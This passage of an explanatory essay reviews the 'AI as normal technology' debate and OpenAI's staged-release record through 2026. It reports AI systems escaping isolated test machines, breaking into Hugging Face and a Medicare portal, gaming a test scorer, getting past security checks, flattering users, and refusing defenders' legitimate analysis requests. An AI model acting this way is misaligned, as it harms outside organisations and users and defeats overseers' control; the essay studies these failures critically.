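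Nobody knows the real numbers. The AI researcher Sam Marks has argued that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to practise. Yudkowsky expects the most important problems to appear only when a system is strong enough to win. The book's reviewer for Lawfare concluded that its argument depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

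### Misuse does not wait

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the original essay one of the best things he had read about AI. He agreed that economic growth and employment looked much as expected for an ordinary new technology. He also listed patterns that are normal in the history of technology, including a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as in coal mining, and a contest between attack and defence that eventually settles down. He then asked what would follow if the essay was wrong.

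Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson worries that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers did not expect, and thinks this could justify extraordinary regulation. Ethan Zuckerman had made a similar complaint in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), calling AI far harder to know than electricity or the internet.

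They answer that slow adoption explains why AI will not transform employment quickly, but it does not protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker does not have to retrain staff or wait for a committee's approval. Their argument about misuse depends instead on how well society prepares and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

They present this as a clarification, and their first essay did discuss misuse separately. Even so, it limits how much reassurance the theory can offer. They had suggested in their guide that people need not worry so much about how fast AI's capabilities develop, since harm comes only with use. But if attackers can use a new capability as soon as they get it, the speed of development matters a great deal.

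On computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the internet's recovery from the worms of the early 2000s. They add that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and that these tools have helped defenders more than attackers. But they do not expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices as badly defended. In 2026, AI found flaws much faster than people repaired them, which supports their warning.

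On biological weapons, they argue that information is only a small part of the problem, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The best direct test so far supports them. In a trial published in 2026 by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices spent several weeks trying to carry out laboratory procedures related to making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with access to AI models completed the central tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. However, the AI group did somewhat better at most individual steps, and the models dated from mid-2025. The trial is also weak evidence of how much AI could help trained biologists.

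Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have not invested in resilience, which is its main weakness. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to act together for years, while a president can restrict AI companies with one order. A policy should be judged by how governments would actually carry it out. Restriction may be brittle, but resilience offers no protection without funding. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments do not act now, events may force them into harsher measures later.

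### How much time a restriction buys

According to the second essay, the best AI models are "at most a few months" ahead of those available to everyone. If this is right, restricting a dangerous capability to a small group can delay its spread only briefly.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had taken between 5 and 22 months to match the best closed models on several tests. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months on a combined index. These figures describe general ability, and the lag could be longer for a particular dangerous skill. They also cover only released models, so the true gap is larger when a company keeps its strongest model private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

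In September 2026, the leading open-weight model still trailed Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, while SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported 46.3 for the open-weight model. The difference in points can't be converted directly into a lag in months.

Whether a few months are worth having depends on what defenders need to do with them.

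| Defensive task | Time it took | Finished within 3 months? | Finished within 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a serious flaw that Anthropic reported in 2026, on average | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the PHP patches of 2026 | 71 days | Yes | Yes |
| Getting the patch against the Slammer worm onto every machine | More than 6 months | No | Unknown |
| Developing and approving the first Covid vaccines | About 11 months | No | Barely |

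A three-month delay is long enough to write a patch for most software, but not to get everyone to install it. It is almost useless against a new biological virus unless governments have already built most of the defence. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can help defenders, and they consider tests before release a fairly mild intervention. They object to relying on delay alone. Supporters of restriction could agree and still want the delay, since a few months of preparation are better than none.

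### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions in 2025. They thought AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but that elections and arguments involve so much chance that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance. Alexander replied that people in 1980 might have said the same about pundits, before researchers discovered much better forecasters.

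The evidence on persuasion has moved against Narayanan and Kapoor. Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. These experts were the sort of trained people Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But their prediction was about people acting against their own interests, and they had said in advance that charitable giving is a poor test because people often give willingly.

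A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and his colleagues comes closer. People answered quiz questions for money while an AI model or another person tried to steer them towards particular answers. The AI was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers, and people who believed those wrong answers earned less. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training, and the losses were small. The people who lost money were also deceived about which answer would pay, so they did not knowingly harm themselves. Nobody has shown that AI can talk people into seriously dangerous acts more often than a skilled manipulator can. But the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, looks wrong.

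The prediction about forecasting has held up better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing contest between AI models and people. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, the best human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. AI had already overtaken the typical member of the public.

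The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would have closed the gap of 0.020 in about fifteen months, around the end of 2026. The institute later moved its projection to the middle of 2027. The contest includes many questions about prices and other statistics, so it is only a rough test of geopolitical forecasting. The prediction was that AI would not do meaningfully better than the best forecasters, so matching them would not refute it.

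In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the limit is not fixed, because better data improves everyone's forecasts, and that people will forecast better by using AI. This is reasonable, but it could make the prediction impossible to refute if every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. A fairer test is whether people working with an AI model forecast better than the same model working alone, since in chess people no longer improve on the computer's play.

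### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who brought the group together, had gone to a workshop that summer hoping to find predictions for the next few years on which the participants strongly disagreed, but they found none.

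Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people and more cheaply, and that if such systems were built and widely used within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* writers thought this more likely than not, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it in that time, because they think such a system would have to learn from long use in the real world.

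The group expected AI to match human experts on most existing tests soon, perhaps by 2027 or 2028, but thought it might still fail to book a flight in 2029. The first part of that forecast is on track so far. One of the tests they named, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 under the foundation's standard conditions. The best score when the test launched in March was about 0.5 per cent.

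Their agreement on policy is more surprising. Both sides say that alignment is still unsolved and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They also want governments to watch for secret, rapid improvement in AI, which both consider dangerous. These measures would have been useful in the incidents of 2026, when AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

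The two sides still disagree about what should happen if these measures fail. *AI 2027* predicts that monitoring and other controls will stop working as systems become much more capable than people, so it treats solving alignment as essential. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment one useful safeguard among several.

### Facts and the burden of proof

Several of these disputes are about facts, and time or research should settle them. People can measure how quickly AI spreads, how far open-weight models lag, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and how much AI research the models do themselves. Researchers can also check whether a safeguard that works on one generation of models still works on the next, which is the closest anyone can safely come to testing the first critical attempt. According to a commenter on *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he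 would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight away in 2025 or 2026. The two sides would have to agree on how often such an assistant could fail and still count as working.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm to society as a licensing rule that would help to prevent it. The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If informed estimates of that reduction range from 0.01 to 10 points, the evidence does not settle whether to adopt the rule. Somebody who thinks the government must justify its restrictions will reject it, while somebody who thinks developers must show that their products are safe will accept it.

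Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justifying restrictions on the government. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which early in 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until astronomers measured its path more precisely. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

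Alexander objects that this treats great uncertainty as evidence of safety. He recalls early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth of Covid cases and others replied that most alarming trends come to nothing. The second group's rule was sensible, but following it that month was disastrous. He also doubts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nuclear war is a different kind of risk, because skilled forecasters' estimates of its probability have differed by a factor of ten.

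The asteroid example partly supports both sides. Astronomers responded to a 2 per cent risk by pointing more telescopes at the asteroid, rather than dismissing the risk as speculative, and nobody began evacuating cities. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond to AI in a similar way, by funding research and requiring companies to report failures. But the asteroid was seven years away and could not speed up, so waiting a few weeks for better measurements did no harm. Alexander and his colleagues think there may not be that much time with AI.

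Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson, say they would demand stronger reasons for a restriction if it responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it falls on companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or if the government bypasses the usual democratic process. They do not rule out such measures. They recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that eventually passed was a compromise that applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. That rule works when investigators can find the person responsible and most of the public survives the crime.

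## AI released in stages, 2019 to 2026

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using the lessons from each release to make the next one safer. Much of the evidence on it comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which has practised it since 2019 and written about it at length. The practice relies on a model's remaining faults showing up as people use it. In 2026, however, OpenAI's models did some of their worst damage during training and testing, before any public release.

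### GPT-2 and the misuse nobody expected

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It first published only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025). OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published their own copy.

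At each stage OpenAI could withhold the next version, but it could not take back what it had already published. From June 2020 it kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so it could watch for misuse and cut off people's access.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company's staff had worried most about political propaganda, but caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. In a trial, the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and the staff came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

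Experts had predicted the wrong harm and taken a precaution against it, and they discovered the mistake only because people were using the model. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and skilled propagandists hide their work. In May 2024 OpenAI reported stopping five covert influence campaigns, some of them run from Russia and China, so the original fear of propaganda may have been premature rather than wrong.

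### The "continuous world" and the burden of proof

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained why the company releases AI in stages. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which OpenAI says was its approach to GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and says that in this "continuous world" the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

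Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was first author of its 2022 report, objected to this history. He had helped plan GPT-2's release, and he said it was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Nobody had planned the release around a sudden jump. Nolan quotes his worry that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof in which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern.

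Brundage's account of GPT-2 fits the dates, but his point about the burden of proof matters more. Suppose a company releases a model to a few people and hears of no harm. That is enough to justify a wider release if critics have to show that the model is dangerous, but if the company has to show that the model is safe, it must also find out whether it would have heard of any harm.

Other critics doubted that AI progress would be continuous. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, supports the practice for today's models but argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it is worthwhile only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. He expects safety methods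 to stop working around the time failures become much more dangerous, because greater ability causes both. He also thinks a company can experiment more boldly with a model it can switch off than with one it has published.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this criticism. In its statement, the company described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said that some future models may be safe only if access is limited to trusted users.

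The philosopher Moti Mizrahi attacked the practice of releasing AI in stages in 2023. In an article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, he imagined a drug company announcing that gradual release was the best way to deal with its drug's known safety problems. Nobody would accept this, he argued, because drug companies must first test their products on people who have agreed to take part, and he wanted the same rule for AI.

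The comparison with drug trials works well for consent, since most people affected by a chatbot never agreed to be in an experiment. It is less useful for predicting what a trial would find, because a drug trial measures a few outcomes that doctors chose beforehand, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. A chatbot can also pass a trial because users like it, even if what they like is bad for them, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

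### A fast correction and a slower one

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had preferred the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly wrong, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway. One cause was probably a change in training that rewarded answers users had given a thumbs-up.

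Users complained publicly within days. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and by 29 April it had restored the older version for most users. The correction took only about five days because the fault was obvious in ordinary conversations, a recent change had caused it, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone from its own computers.

The law has dealt much more slowly with chatbots and suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a judge let most of her case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Both companies agreed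 to settle in January 2026.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September, 171 days after his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November.

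Statistics are unlikely to settle these disputes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 a year, so roughly 72,000 deaths by suicide would be expected each year among 800 million people even if chatbots did not exist. A chatbot could cause or prevent hundreds of deaths without noticeably changing that total. Courts have better evidence about individuals because they can read transcripts of what the chatbot wrote, but they still have to judge what the person would have done otherwise.

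The newer lawsuits cover more than suicide. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the use of its technology in connection with a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account about eight months before the shooting but had not told the police.

### A model that kept trying

In 2026 developers were using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for days and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI let a limited number of its own staff use the model, and it soon behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed.

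In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal message service, but the task's instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its computer, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly removed the entry, but other people had already seen the idea, and six later record-breaking entries in the same competition cited it. In another case, the model got around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private answers, and stated openly that it was doing so.

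OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, a weakness similar to the one in ChatGPT's long conversations, and trained it to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

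According to this account, every step of the correction worked, and the public never used the faulty version. But OpenAI published no dates for the failures or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. It also tested the safeguards on the kind of failure it had designed them to catch.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff realized that other OpenAI agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

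In May and June OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many agents at once on isolated computers and had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May one agent left a note for others in a shared store of software, and on 26 May one reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. But the leaders who responded when the store broke down in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. They repaired the faults they could see and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

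On 11 July AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. By 16 July the company had blocked the route the agents had used and told the public about the intrusion, though it didn't know whose model was responsible.

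Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The company connected the agents to the attack the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in and made repairs before OpenAI knew anything was wrong.

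OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain answers to a difficult cybersecurity test. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could make the answers look honestly earned. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Others refused, and a few objected in writing. The agents had no need to disguise how they got their answers, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

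The most difficult questions did the most to provoke this behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93/0.22) / (0.07/0.78) ≈ 47

This suggests a remedy, which OpenAI has adopted: rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or impossible.

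OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses in public products, to measure everything the models could do. It later found that the standing instructions and surrounding software in ChatGPT can reduce this kind of attack more than a hundredfold. The operators at Chernobyl were also running a test with safety systems switched off when their reactor exploded. Testing what a dangerous system can do may be riskier than using it normally, so such tests need stronger containment.

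Safeguards also hindered the defenders. When staff at Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models refused because the records looked like an attacker's requests. The staff instead used an open-weight model from a Chinese developer and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that restricting capable models can weaken defence, at least when nobody has arranged access for defenders in advance.

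### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review billions of its earlier training and test runs, where it found another break-in. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent researching public spending on medicines failed to obtain unpublished data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official messages to reconstruct what followed.

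OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They began to verify the flaw on 14 September. The office of Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, learned of it nine days after the email, and he told the public on 24 September.

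OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent had read non-public files and written a small test file to the server. The company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That reasonably explains part of the 29 days between discovery and the email, but anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have exploited it. Australia's own monitoring also missed the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a government inquiry will examine why.

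Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It disclosed a fourth case in September.

The people at these organisations had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and they were at risk whether or not the public could use the models. Mizrahi's rule that companies should test AI in controlled conditions before selling it would not have protected them, because the harm came from tests whose controls failed. The 1970s rules for recombinant DNA are a closer precedent than drug approval, since they covered the laboratory work itself.

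### Where the time went

The bracketed numbers in the table are days from the start of each harm. The table includes a smaller incident on 20 September 2026, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error.

| Case | Harm began | Developer noticed | Others learned of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April (3) | At once, through use | Old version restored by 29 April (5) |
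| Long-running model | No date published | No date published | 20 July 2026 | No date published |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (54) | Agency emailed 10 September (83); public told 24 September (97) | Agency began checking the flaw 14 September (87) |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19 July (8) | Attack public 16 July (5); OpenAI's role public 21 July (10) | Way in closed by 16 July (5); new controls announced by 26 August (46) |
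| September incident | 20 September 2026 | Same day | By 25 September (5) | Training resumed with new controls 1 October (11) |

(The Australian government counts 84 days to the email, because the break-in happened on 18 June in the United States.)

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the first of the three dated incidents of 2026, 8 days to notice the second and less than a day to notice the third. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but better monitoring may explain the difference. The company's monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it improved its monitors using what it had learned from that attack. The September incident was a fairer test because OpenAI had not already learned from it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему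 Control Room*, OpenAI credits the monitor with catching that incident.

It is less clear that disclosure of failures to other people has improved. On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such failures, with six examples. Tom's Hardware notes that Medicare was not among the examples and that the framework puts cases involving outside organisations on a slower track. There are good reasons to keep a flaw secret from the public until somebody fixes it, but they don't justify keeping it from the website's owner.

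### What stopped and what resumed

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had suspended some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

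OpenAI's second pause, after the September incident, lasted 11 days. In that time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their isolated computers and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these flaws, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

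One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's programmers had fixed the fault in February without realizing it was a security risk, and had not released a new version. Ordinary users therefore went without the fix for eight months.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's work. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a trial review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

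OpenAI also restricted access to its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get those abilities in full. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Project Glasswing. By early December OpenAI was offering its Astra models to more developers and businesses, including through a coding tool owned by SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

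Astra is a good test of whether companies learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Britain's AI Security Institute ran an early version in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that this version carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model completes more of the attacks it attempts, so the difference does not prove that Astra was more inclined to attack. But OpenAI had clearly not trained the behaviour out of Astra, and was relying on safeguards around the model.

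OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the clearest case of a developer learning enough from earlier failures to stop before the next release. Because OpenAI gave up a product, the decision is better evidence of caution than a promise would be.

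OpenAI has also shifted its researchers' effort towards safety. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and grew much faster after the Hugging Face attack. The attack seems to have persuaded the company to do more safety work of the kind that might have prevented it.

### Auditors and regulators

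OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume. Governments have begun to claim some say in such decisions, but most of their new powers are limited or untested.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord under which the companies will have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator there could have acted on the warnings of late May if shown them and given the authority to stop the tests.

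State laws are binding but narrow. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare break-in. But California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in as a loss of control. The reports go to state officials, who may have no way to warn a health agency in Australia.

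The European Union has more power over the companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable models, test them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Business Times put OpenAI's revenue at more than 40 billion dollars a year in August, so its maximum fine would be about 1.2 billion dollars, compared with about 1 million in California.

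Other governments are still deciding what to do. Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027 and is considering whether OpenAI committed an offence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Congress has left most of the power with the White House, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. However, Representative Josh Gottheimer has said he is preparing a bill to require testing of the most advanced models.

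### Caught in time, or survivable by chance

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI learned a good deal in 2026. It found failures in a model that its tests had missed, stopped its staff from using the model, and turned the failures into new tests. After the Hugging Face attack, it published a long account of its own mistakes and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. Its monitor caught the next incident quickly, and it shelved a model that did not behave well enough. Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of the break-ins. In at least these cases, critics are wrong to say that AI companies never learn from their failures or never stop.

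On a less reassuring reading, little of the good outcome was planned. OpenAI had already built a monitor for its long-running model, but the monitor did not cover the tests that went wrong. Staff saw the warning signs 46 days before the attack. The developer's defences failed, though the victim's worked. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test, and destroying things would not have helped. They also wrote down their plans in words that investigators could read. Forlini points out that the next target could be a bank or a hospital.

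The number of harmless incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each case was a separate incident with the same chance of causing a disaster, a hundred without one would be good evidence only that the chance is below about 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, another hundred incidents would have a 95 per cent chance of including a disaster. The real figure is surely far lower for an agent looking up health statistics. We know this from examining what the agent did and what it could reach, so the transcripts are more useful than the count.

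Both readings are right about part of the record. The process corrected failures that were small enough to correct, as it had with boilers and software, and it did so faster as the year went on. But the record does not show that it would work for a failure from which nobody can recover, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Such a warning helps only if people change what they do before the next one, and OpenAI was training its most capable models again 11 weeks after the attack.
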